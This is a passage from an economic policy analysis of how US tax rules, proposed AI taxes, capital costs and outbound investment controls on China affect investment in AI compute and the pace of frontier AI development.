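The credit also does little for a lab that owes no tax. The credit can offset roughly three quarters of a company's tax bill, and the company can carry any unused credit forward for up to 20 years. Start-ups with annual receipts of $5 million or less can instead use up to $500,000 of credit a year against payroll tax, for up to five years. That amount might pay for two or three engineers at a very small company but would make no difference to a frontier lab.

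### State sales tax exemptions

More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the sales tax rate is 6%. Without an exemption, a company would pay $60 million on $1 billion of chips, or about $47 million after deducting the tax from its federal taxable profit. The exemption is worth nearly twice as much as federal expensing. It also helps loss-making companies, because companies owe sales tax whether or not they make a profit.

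A state exemption has a large effect on where companies build. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the data centre investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Most of that investment would presumably have gone to another state, so the estimate is weak evidence about total computing in the country. But so many states offer the exemption that together they lower the cost of chips across most of the United States.

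### How much more companies invest

Economists predict a tax rule's effect on investment by estimating how much it changes the user cost of an asset, meaning what the asset must earn each year to be worth buying. They then multiply that change by an elasticity, the percentage change in investment for each 1% change in user cost.

Tax multiplies the user cost of a chip by (1 − *tz*)/(1 − *t*). On the five-year schedule, at an 8% discount rate, this factor is 1.033. With expensing it is exactly 1, because the government in effect pays 21% of the chip's cost and takes 21% of what the chip earns. Expensing therefore lowers the user cost by 3.2%.

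The Congressional Research Service reports that a 1% fall in the user cost of research raises research by about 1% in older studies and by 2% to 4% in recent ones. If chip purchases respond similarly, expensing would raise them by 3% to 13%. The Service estimates that the 2025 law lowered the user cost of research by 2.5%, after allowing for the change to the research credit, which implies a 2.5% to 10% increase in research. The credit itself has a larger effect, an estimated increase of 9% to 34%. Some of any extra spending may go to higher pay for researchers rather than more research.

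Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) studied earlier first-year deductions by comparing industries that buy longer-lived equipment, and so gain more from deducting the cost sooner, with industries that buy shorter-lived equipment. They found that the deductions raised eligible investment by about 10% in 2001-2004 and 17% in 2008-2010. Small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Companies responded when the deduction reduced their tax that year, but not when it only added to losses they could use later.

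These findings suggest a weaker response among the companies building AI data centres. The corporate tax rate was 35% in the periods Zwick and Mahon studied, so early deductions were worth more than they are now. Chips also have a short tax life, and their main buyers are among the world's largest companies. Start-ups are smaller and often short of cash, but those without taxable profits get no immediate saving.

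Economy-wide forecasts are also modest. In *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, Brosy reports the Tax Policy Center's projection that the permanent rules on equipment, research and interest will raise American investment by 1.5% by 2035. The projected increase from the 2025 law as a whole is smaller, at 1%, because extra government borrowing leaves less money for private investment.

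### Large companies' tax bills since 2025

Six companies received $83 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta accounted for $68 billion of it. Much of this was not a reward for building data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together saved nearly $51 billion compared with paying 21% of their profits. Wamhoff and Gardner break down the main tax breaks they reported:

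| Tax break | Saving in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Faster deduction of equipment | $15.3 billion |
| Catch-up deductions for research in 2022-2024 | $13.8 billion |
| Stock options | $9.7 billion |
| Research credit | $8.8 billion |
| Lower rate on some foreign sales | $4.5 billion |

The catch-up deductions could not have encouraged research that companies had already done, though they left more cash for new projects.

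*Income Taxes*, a note in Amazon's annual report, shows that the company's federal tax for the year fell from $9.0 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, while its American profit before tax rose from $61.9 billion to $89.5 billion. Amazon says that faster deductions change only the timing of its tax payments. The note partly supports this, since it shows that Amazon's deferred tax liability for depreciation rose by $6.9 billion.

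Amazon's deferred tax liability on investments rose even more, from $2.1 billion to $13.1 billion, probably mostly because its unsold stake in Anthropic had gained value. Some of the gap between Amazon's profits and its tax bill may therefore come from the ordinary rule that a gain is taxable only on sale. Groz (2026) reports that faster deductions saved Amazon $6.5 billion in 2025 and Microsoft close to $12 billion.

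A minimum tax, generally 15% of the profits that the largest corporations report to shareholders, limits these savings for some companies. Congress exempted faster deductions for equipment from this tax, but not the catch-up deductions for research. Meta recorded a $15.93 billion charge in 2025 because it expected the minimum tax to cancel much of its future savings. It reversed $8.03 billion of that charge after the Treasury relaxed the rule (Meta, 2026).

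### The 2025 law and demand for AI

The White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025) credits the law with accelerating investment and quotes companies that agree, including AT&T, which expected to save up to $8 billion in cash over two years and spend some of it on its network. Companies have good reason to praise a law that cuts their taxes, and their statements don't show how much they would have invested without it.

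The timing of the AI build-out suggests that the law was not its main cause. The four technology companies raised their capital spending by more than half in 2024, when the first-year deduction was shrinking and they still had to deduct their research costs over several years. In January 2026 they planned to spend at least $640 billion that year. By October they had raised their plans to between $720 billion and $740 billion, although the deduction rules had not changed.

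Demand for computing grew quickly over the same period. Operating income at Amazon's cloud business rose from $10.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $16.6 billion a year later, according to Amazon (2026). The company expects the business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If that forecast is right, a 3% difference in chip costs will rarely decide whether Amazon builds a data centre.

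The stronger argument for the law's importance is that the companies have less cash to spare. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell assets or cut spending to cover the shortfall, and a tax saving makes the shortfall smaller.

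Even so, the savings are small next to the spending. Amazon paid $4.9 billion less federal tax in cash in 2025 than in 2024, which would cover about six days of its capital spending at the pace of late 2026. It also has little federal tax left to cut, so further deductions may only add to the losses it can deduct in later years, as they do for a lab.

Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed denying expensing to AI data centres. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson) estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. It forecasts yearly revenue that starts at $6.9 billion in 2027 and turns negative by 2034, because companies would take the deductions later instead of losing them.

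The forecast assumes that the bill would affect only $65 billion of investment in 2027. That looks low, since Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend $1 trillion that year. Much of that, though, would go on buildings, foreign sites and equipment for other uses. If the bill affected more investment, it would raise more money in the early years, but most of it would still be tax that the government would otherwise have collected later.

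## How far higher taxes or dearer capital would slow AI

Most of the AI taxes proposed by American politicians would probably delay progress by days or weeks, or by a few months if investment responds strongly. To delay it by a year, a tax would have to permanently reduce AI companies' computing power to about 60% below what it would otherwise be. Venture investment fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, but frontier models kept improving because the labs' largest backers kept spending.

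### Taxes on investors' gains

The simplest proposal is to tax long-term capital gains at the same rates as wages. Wamhoff and colleagues describe versions that would apply only to high-income households and would also limit the rule that exempts heirs from tax on gains made before they inherited. The top federal rate on long-term gains would rise from 23.8% to 40.8%. Congress could instead raise the rate on carried interest alone, which would affect fund managers but not founders or the other investors in a fund. In mid-2026 PitchBook-NVCA expected no major tax bill soon but called carried interest an "active revenue-offset risk", meaning that Congress might tax it more heavily to fund other measures.

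Both changes fall on the profits of investors, founders or fund managers, so they reach research only indirectly.

Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax billionaires' unrealised gains every year became more relevant to AI when Anthropic listed, because the yearly tax would apply only to tradable shares. A founder whose $10 billion of listed shares rose by 20% in a year would owe $476 million, or 23.8% of her $2 billion gain, and could pay by selling about 4% of her shares. The lab would lose no cash, but if many large shareholders sold at once, its share price might fall, and it would then get less for any new shares it issued.

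### Taxes on AI use, data centres and shares

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would fall mainly on deployment, meaning customers' use of finished models. Large AI companies would pay the higher of two taxes, one on the value of the tokens they sell and one on their AI revenue, according to Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). PRIA's summary of the bill, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and some research uses would be exempt. Casar introduced the bill on 6 August, and the House sent it to two committees.

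A 3% tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic about $510 million on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, nearly doubling its operating loss. If it had passed none of the tax on to customers and had covered it entirely by cutting computing, its computing budget would have fallen by about 5%.

Irwin and colleagues also want to tax tokens, and they favour taxing finished AI services because this would do little to discourage AI development. They would add a percentage to the customer's bill. This avoids a problem that Wamhoff and colleagues raise with a fixed charge per token. Companies define tokens differently, and the same prompt produces a different count in each model. Under a fixed charge, a lab could lower its tax by changing how it counts tokens.

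Wyden's data centre tax would also apply to research, because labs train models and serve customers in the same kinds of buildings. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on operators' receipts at a "low single-digit rate". A company that trains models in its own data centre has no receipts from that work, so the staff would calculate a minimum from the centre's costs plus a profit margin. The minimum would apply to operators with very large data centre assets, for example more than $25 billion. It would also apply to any centre that mostly serves one very large customer, perhaps one that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spent nearly five times that amount on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

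Senator Wyden's draft legislation, released on 23 October, includes provisions to deny data centres expensing, research credits and a tax break for investing in poor areas, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Wyden's staff do not expect these provisions to end the building boom, and they argue that data centres no longer need special incentives. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, also predicts that companies will build them without subsidies.

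Other politicians would tax data centres' electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants larger centres to pay more, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour. Techstrong.it calculates that a one-gigawatt centre could owe about $87.6 million a year. Such a centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so the tax would probably add about 1% to its yearly cost.

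Virginia enacted a similar tax in the summer of 2026. Data centres there pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, including on power they generate themselves, up to a combined $600 million a year for two years. They would reach that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant load of 6.2 gigawatts, and using more electricity would not increase the industry's total tax. Virginia still subsidises the industry overall because it kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which costs the state roughly three times as much as the new tax can raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

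Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take half the shares of large AI companies, but a second levy in the bill could matter more for research. A company would also have to give the government one new share for every share it later issued to investors or staff. If a lab sold $10 billion of shares to pay for a new computing cluster, the government would receive the same number for free, so the existing private shareholders would gain only if the cluster added more than $20 billion to the lab's value. Without the second levy, the threshold would be $10 billion.

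A lab in that position would prefer to borrow or reinvest its revenue, but a young lab with little revenue might be unable to do either. The bill exempts companies with yearly AI receipts of $200 million or less, which would protect new labs for a while. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on 18 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

| Measure | Design | Status | Falls mainly on |
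|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tax on capital gains or carried interest | Top rate of 40.8% instead of 23.8% | Proposed | Profits of investors, founders or fund managers |
| Wyden's tax on unrealised gains | Yearly tax on billionaires' tradable shares | Proposed | Profits of the richest shareholders |
| Casar's AI tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever is more | In committee | Deployment |
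| Wyden's data centre tax | Low single-digit share of receipts, and fewer tax breaks | Draft | Research and deployment |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced | Research and deployment |
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year | Law | Research and deployment |
| Sanders's share levy | Half of existing shares and half of new ones | In committee | Shareholders and new share sales |

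None of these measures specifically targets the compute that labs use to train models. A tax on that compute would be the most direct way to slow research, but officials would have to distinguish training from answering customers' questions, which can be done on the same chips.

### Raising money or slowing AI

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. This is partly arithmetic, since a tax slows AI only to the extent that it stops the taxed activity, and activity that has stopped yields no revenue.

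The outcome depends on the elasticity of compute purchases, or how strongly companies respond to a higher price. Wyden's staff expect the largest technology companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. Suppose Congress put a 26% tax on all of that spending and the companies paid the whole tax themselves:

| Elasticity | Fall in compute purchases | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $180 billion |
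| 1 | 20% | $143 billion |
| 4 | 60% | $72 billion |

Michel opposes such taxes partly because he thinks the tax base is "too small and too elastic" to raise much. If he is right about the elasticity, a compute tax would raise less revenue than hoped but slow AI more than its supporters expect.

The two goals conflict less at very high tax rates. With an elasticity of 1, companies would respond to a 150% tax by spending the same $700 billion as before, but $420 billion would go to the government and $280 billion to data centres, a 60% cut in purchases. That rate is 50 times the 3% in Casar's bill, however, so Gordon and Patel's point fairly describes the taxes that politicians are proposing.

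Gordon and Patel also discuss a tax on windfall profits, meaning profits well above what a company needed to justify its investment. In principle, companies would still make those investments, so it would be a good way to share the gains from AI but would do little to slow its development. The tax might also take years to raise much revenue.

### The fall in venture investment from 2021 to 2023

Venture investment in American companies fell by 54% between 2021 and 2023. Investment in AI companies fell from $121.2 billion to $70.6 billion (42%). Capital became more expensive as the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which let investors earn a decent return without taking the risks of a start-up. The number of deals fell by only 21% between 2021 and 2023, according to PitchBook-NVCA, so most of the drop came from a fall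 in the average size of rounds.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, in the middle of this slump. One reason the slump didn't prevent these releases is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so it had probably paid for most of the work with money raised before capital became scarce. Any effect on research would have appeared a year or two later.

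A slowdown did not clearly appear then either, because the labs' main backers were large technology companies investing profits from their existing businesses, not venture funds. Microsoft kept funding OpenAI, and Amazon and Google made their first multibillion-dollar commitments to Anthropic that autumn. The companies that suffered were start-ups that had raised money at high valuations in 2021 and then could not raise more.

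The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter also kept growing in 2023, at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. The most advanced chips were so scarce that a lab with more money would have had trouble spending it quickly.

ChatGPT's success makes the test harder to interpret, because it made investors much keener on AI just as higher interest rates were making them warier of start-ups in general. Without it, AI funding would probably have fallen further. It is also impossible to observe how much better the models of 2024 would have been if capital had stayed cheap. The episode is good evidence that frontier labs can survive a collapse in ordinary venture funding, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if technology companies stopped funding them too.

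A future slump could also be worse for the labs. AI companies received 34% of American venture investment in 2021 and 86% in the first half of 2026. PitchBook-NVCA attributes the high valuations of 2021 to low interest rates, which lifted prices across the market, and those of 2026 mainly to expectations of fast growth in AI revenue. If investors lost faith in that growth, frontier labs would be among the first affected. The labs also need far more money than they did in 2022.

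### Dearer capital in 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

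The fall made it more expensive for labs to raise money, but they could still raise it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion two weeks after the worst day, although OpenAI lowered the target for its next round. A lab that sells more shares to raise the same sum dilutes its existing shareholders, but it can still buy the same number of chips.

Borrowing matters more than it did in 2022. The Bank of England warned in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters. Interest rates rose in 2026, which makes new debt more expensive.

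Higher interest rates raise the price of compute only modestly. Suppose a data centre company borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years. At 8% interest it pays $2.50 billion a year, and at 9% it pays $2.57 billion, or 2.6% more. Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so the loan is short and most of each payment goes towards the chips themselves rather than interest. Buildings and power plants last much longer, so a rise in interest rates increases their yearly cost by a larger percentage.

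CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to labs, shows that a business can grow quickly while paying a lot for capital. It sold five-year bonds at 9.25% in May 2025, when the largest technology companies could borrow at about 5%. On a five-year loan, that difference raises the annual payments for the same chips by about 12%. CoreWeave's revenue still more than doubled in 2025, because labs were willing to pay high rents.

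The more serious danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and financing of this kind makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. If several data centre companies lost access to credit at the same time, labs could lose compute they had already arranged to rent. The events of autumn 2026 are too recent to show whether this will happen, because the data centres that opened that year had arranged their financing earlier.

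### Turning lost money into lost time

A simple formula converts a loss of compute into a delay. Let *C* be the compute available today and *g* the factor by which it grows each year, so that after *t* years there is *C* × *gᵗ*. Now suppose that a tax leaves compute a share *c* below this path in every year, while the growth rate stays the same. Reaching any given level then takes *d* years longer, where *gᵈ* × (1 − *c*) = 1. Solving for *d* gives:

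*d = ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)*

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% cut in the computing power sold would delay the industry by about six weeks, and a 50% cut by about nine months. A 60% cut would delay it by a full year, because it would reduce this year's sales to last year's level.

A cut in chip purchases would cause a lasting delay only if the cut continued. When purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all those in use. If companies bought 10% fewer chips for one year and then returned to their original plans, the industry would end that year with 6% less compute, about three and a half weeks behind. A year later, the missing chips would be only 2.4% of the total, and the delay would be about ten days.

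A fall in the growth rate does more damage because the loss accumulates. If compute doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 5.0. After 5.0 years, compute would be about a third of what it would have been at the faster rate.

A constant tax generally reduces the amount of compute but not its subsequent growth rate. To limit growth to 2-fold a year, a government would have to keep raising the tax. With an elasticity of 1, the tax would have to raise the cost of compute by a further 25% every year and would reach about 205% after five years. With an elasticity of 4, it would reach about 32% over the same period.

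Tighter capital markets could lower the growth rate even if taxes don't rise. Much of the recent growth came from companies spending more each year, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Further increases in spending will depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who may eventually want a much higher return before they provide more money.

### The tax each delay would require

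Under the formula, if the elasticity is *e*, a tax on compute of *gᵈᐟᵉ* − 1 would cause a delay of *d* years. The table uses elasticities of 1 and 4, the ends of the range that the Congressional Research Service reports for research spending. Nobody has measured the elasticity for frontier compute.

The last two columns give the capital gains rate that would raise the yearly cost of compute by the same amount. These rates apply if labs pay for all their compute by selling shares to investors who owe the tax, want a return of 15% a year after tax, and hold their shares for five years, and if chips also last five years.

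| Delay | Lasting cut in compute | Compute tax, strong response | Compute tax, weak response | Capital gains rate, strong response | Capital gains rate, weak response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10% | 2.7% | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| Three months | 20% | 5.9% | 26% | 37% | 61% |
| Six months | 37% | 12% | 58% | 47% | 79% |
| One year | 60% | 26% | 150% | 61% | 94% |

Wyden's tax on data centre receipts would cause a delay of three and a half to 14 weeks if its rate were 3%, it covered all the compute that labs use, and labs paid the whole increase in costs. This estimate also assumes that data centres would lose expensing, which would add about another 3% to the cost of their chips. Salinas's electricity tax would cause a delay of four days to about two weeks. In the example where Anthropic paid Casar's tax entirely out of its computing budget, it would fall about three weeks behind.

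A real tax increase would slow AI much less than the capital gains columns show, because most of the money in frontier labs comes from investors who do not pay the individual rate. If every investor were a taxed individual, a 40.8% rate would make compute cost about 8% more and delay AI development by one to four months. If taxed individuals supplied a tenth of the money and the rest cost the same as before, the delay would be three days to two weeks.

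Even a very high tax on individual investors could do no more than drive them all away. Individuals could have supplied at most about a tenth of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round. If a lab lost that share and nobody replaced it, the formula gives a delay of six weeks. Other investors would probably replace much of the money. The six-week maximum doesn't include the effect of founders who never start a lab because of the tax, which could be larger or zero.

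### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only progress from more compute, but researchers also learn to get more from the same chips. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued regardless of funding, a lab could make up for lost chips sooner. A 10% cut would delay it by less than three weeks, and a 50% cut by a little over four months.

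Those shorter delays are probably underestimates for the labs, since researchers need compute to test new methods. A lab with half the chips can run fewer experiments, so its methods would also improve more slowly.

AI systems that do research make the estimate less certain, because they could lengthen or shorten the delay. A lab that gets its next model late also starts late on everything the model would have helped it discover, so the delay could grow. But if AI eventually made progress five times as fast, the lab could make up a given shortfall in compute in about a fifth of the time.

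Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit the compute that labs spend on making models more capable offers a rough check on the formula. Their illustrative lab would cut that share of its compute from 64% to 15%, a 77% reduction, which the formula converts into a delay of about 19 months. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% limit would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The two figures are similar, although Larsen and Dean were modelling a period when AI speeds up research, an effect the formula ignores.

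Chip shortages can weaken the effect of a tax. If labs want more advanced chips than factories can make, a modest tax need not reduce the number sold. Buyers would offer less for each chip before tax, and the chip-maker would accept a lower profit. A chip-maker that spent $3 billion making chips and sold them for $10 billion could absorb the entire 26% tax and still make a large profit. In later years, lower profits might lead it to build fewer factories, and the tax would then start to slow AI.

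Labs also choose where to cut compute. If Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab lost a tenth of its total compute, it could avoid cutting research at all by roughly halving the compute it used to serve customers. If it instead took the whole cut from capabilities research, that research would lose about 16% of its compute and fall nearly ten weeks behind. A lab short of money would have good reason to keep its paying customers, while one that feared losing its technical lead would be more likely to protect research.

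## Steering AI investment by country, purpose and ownership

Governments also try to influence which companies receive investment, whether or not the total changes. They can favour chosen industries with tax relief, ban investment in a rival country, press pension funds to invest at home, or take shares in AI companies. Most of these measures select companies by size, nationality or industry, so they affect AI start-ups in general more than the few companies that train frontier models.

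### A tax relief that moves money between industries

The best evidence that a tax relief can redirect venture capital comes from the American QSBS exemption. *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking* (Campello and Junqueira, 2025), a preliminary working paper, studies how investors responded after Congress enlarged the exemption in 2009 and 2010. It follows 158,000 investor-startup pairs between 2004 and 2022.

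In the theory, fund managers receive a fifth of the profits as carried interest but put up little of the capital, so they lose little if a company fails. Suppose a fund makes a single $10 million investment. A safe company would certainly double the money, which earns the managers $2 million. A risky company has an even chance of returning $40 million or nothing. The fund's average profit is the same, but the managers' average share is $3 million. After tax at 23.8%, the risky company is worth $0.76 million more to them than the safe one, and with a full exemption it is worth $1 million more. The exemption therefore adds to the managers' existing incentive to take risks. Angels invest their own money, so the theory predicts that they will respond less to the exemption.

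The results fit this. Campello and Junqueira compared eligible industries with excluded ones, as Edwards and Todtenhaupt did. After the change, venture funds in eligible industries became 74% more likely to back companies that had nothing to sell yet and 40% more likely to be a company's first backer. Angel investors and corporations did not move towards riskier companies.

The paper also compared the outcomes of investments held for at least five years, which qualify for the exemption, with those of shorter ones. Among venture-backed companies, qualifying investments had a yearly failure rate 1.2 percentage points (71%) higher and were twice as likely to reach a value of $1 billion.

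The evidence that money left the excluded industries is indirect, because the data do not show how much each investor put into each company. Campello and Junqueira therefore looked at capital calls, in which a fund draws on the money its limited partners have pledged. Funds with qualifying investments drew about $28 million more, or 9% of the average, while funds with long-held investments in excluded industries drew less. This difference did not appear when funds first chose their companies, so it may mostly reflect extra money for companies they already owned. Among industries with valuable patents, funds also shifted towards the eligible ones and away from the excluded ones.

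Some of these estimates look too large. California's partial exemption saved investors only about six or seven percentage points of state tax. Yet qualifying investments by Californian funds were 160% more likely to fail while the state exemption existed, and 59% more likely after the state abolished it.

The exemption also distorts the five-year comparison by giving owners a reason to wait before selling. If an investor delays selling a very successful company from year four to year five, that company joins the qualifying group. The group then appears to have more big successes even though no company has done better.

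### A relief limited to AI safety or medicine

Moving money between industries is the aim when a government wants to steer AI, though it is a defect in a policy meant to increase investment overall. Tax relief for AI safety or medical AI could therefore work without raising total investment, probably by drawing money from other software companies.

It would miss much existing safety research, however, because large technology companies would not qualify and non-profit research groups have no shares to sell.

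Companies would also have a reason to relabel themselves. Tern's software finds mistakes in engineering drawings, so Tern could say that it prevents accidents and call its product AI safety. A frontier lab could put its medical work into a subsidiary and sell qualifying shares in it. The subsidiary could then pay to train a general model that the parent also used, and its accounts would show real spending on medical AI.

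Investors already rearrange companies to enlarge the QSBS exemption. Campello and Junqueira describe a practice called packing, in which someone who owns two companies moves patents from one to the other and then merges them. The exemption is limited to ten times the recorded cost of the shares, and packing raises that cost without any new investment.

Tax relief for medical AI would be easier to police than relief for AI safety research, because regulators already decide what counts as a drug or medical device, while nobody has a comparable test of whether research makes AI safer. The government could withhold the medical relief until a company applied for approval of a product.

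Britain's experience suggests that officials can test for risk more easily than for purpose. Its Enterprise Investment Scheme began in 1994 and now lets investors take 30% of an investment off their income tax bill, according to City AM's *The EIS has cost the government £3bn in tax relief*. Gains are tax-free and losses are deductible. An investor who puts in £100,000 gets £30,000 back immediately. If the company fails, she can deduct the remaining £70,000 from her income, which saves £31,500 at a 45% tax rate and reduces her loss to £38,500.

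Parliament at first steered the scheme by excluding particular trades. UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Economic Affairs Second Report* describes how Parliament added shipbuilding, coal and steel to the list. Some investors still found low-risk businesses that qualified. The *Finance Act 2018* (2018) therefore added a general test that the company must aim to grow in the long term and investors must run a significant risk of losing money. The test keeps out many tax shelters but does not favour one kind of research over another.

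About two thirds of investors in the British schemes say they would have taken less risk without the relief. Cowling, Bates and colleagues (2008) found in *Study of the Impact of Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS)* that the investments helped companies expand, but only very slightly.

### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

An investment ban can be more targeted, because the government names the country and the technology. On 9 August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The government does not review every deal, so investors must decide for themselves whether each is legal.

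For AI, the main test is the amount of computing used to train a model. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* gives these thresholds, measured in computational operations:

| Training compute | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of the deal |
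| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequences | Banned |
| More than 10²⁵ | Banned |

Separate provisions cover certain sensitive uses, such as military ones, regardless of the model's size. An investor who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of up to twice the deal's value, and the Treasury can force them to sell.

The best-known Chinese model of the time fell below the main threshold for a ban. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Unless one of the sensitive uses applied, an American investing in a company training such a model would only have had to notify the Treasury.

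Bans based on use have a different weakness, because the same product may serve both civilians and the army. *A guide to the proposed outbound investment regulations*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of 7Invensun, a Chinese eye-tracking company that the chip-maker Qualcomm backed in 2016. CSET found no contract between the company and the Chinese military, but the company had published research with military firms. CSET thought the new programme would probably prohibit a similar investment, though the case was not clear.

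The rules also exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. An American can put money into a foreign venture fund if the fund promises not to use her money for a covered deal. This promise may change little, because a $1 billion fund with $200 million from Americans can buy Chinese AI shares with the other $800 million and use the American money elsewhere.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The law expires after seven years unless Congress renews it (*COINS Act*, 2026). On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). The proposal also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It would apply only to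 investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to AI progressing too fast for any single compute threshold to identify advanced models for long. The flat ban is easier to apply but much less precise, since the definition of AI would include robots, self-driving cars and drones.

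The proposal also tries to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its legal home from China to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or a Chinese person could direct its management. The current rules stay in force until the Treasury issues final ones, which are due by 13 March 2027 and would not be retroactive (*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*).

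### What happened to Chinese AI funding

American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, before the ban took effect. When Biden signed the order, analysts quoted in Toh's *US investment curbs deal ‘major blow’ to Chinese startups* said it would worsen the existing slump. Two months earlier, Sequoia Capital, one of the most important American investors in Chinese technology, had announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm. Some investors may have left early because they expected the restrictions, so the policy could have reduced investment before it became law.

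China's own troubles also reduced investment. From late 2020 the Chinese government cracked down on its large technology companies, and the property market and the wider economy then weakened. Investors had already become more selective about AI. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) notes that Chinese AI funding fell significantly in 2019, four years before the American order.

American investors have not left China completely. They took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or about 57 a year, according to a CSET count reported in WTO Center's *More US curbs undermine global trade order*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says that investors filed about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, which is also about 57 a year. The match is partly coincidence, because the notifications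 include chip companies and exclude banned deals, but the figures still suggest that a good deal of legal investment continued.

Chinese state money filled at least some of the gap. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. Of the Chinese AI companies that received both state and private venture money, 71% received state money first, according to a study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

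However, state money may be a poor substitute. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) reports that start-ups seemed to do worse when the fund's manager was wholly state-owned. This may be because officials choose weaker companies, or because they back useful projects that private investors avoid.

Losing American investors can also mean losing their advice and contacts. The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* predicted that this would hurt as much as the loss of capital, because other investors could replace the money. The study of airline routes also suggests that investors' involvement matters, but *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* cites research finding that foreign venture investors did not raise Chinese start-ups' overall chance of success.

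In 2025 Chinese AI companies raised $13.9 billion in venture capital, about a fourteenth of the American total, according to the OECD. Chinese investors put $17.2 billion into AI companies worldwide that year, so a general shortage of Chinese capital does not explain the low figure. The OECD says AI's share of Chinese venture investment stayed fairly flat because more money went into energy, raw materials and vehicles.

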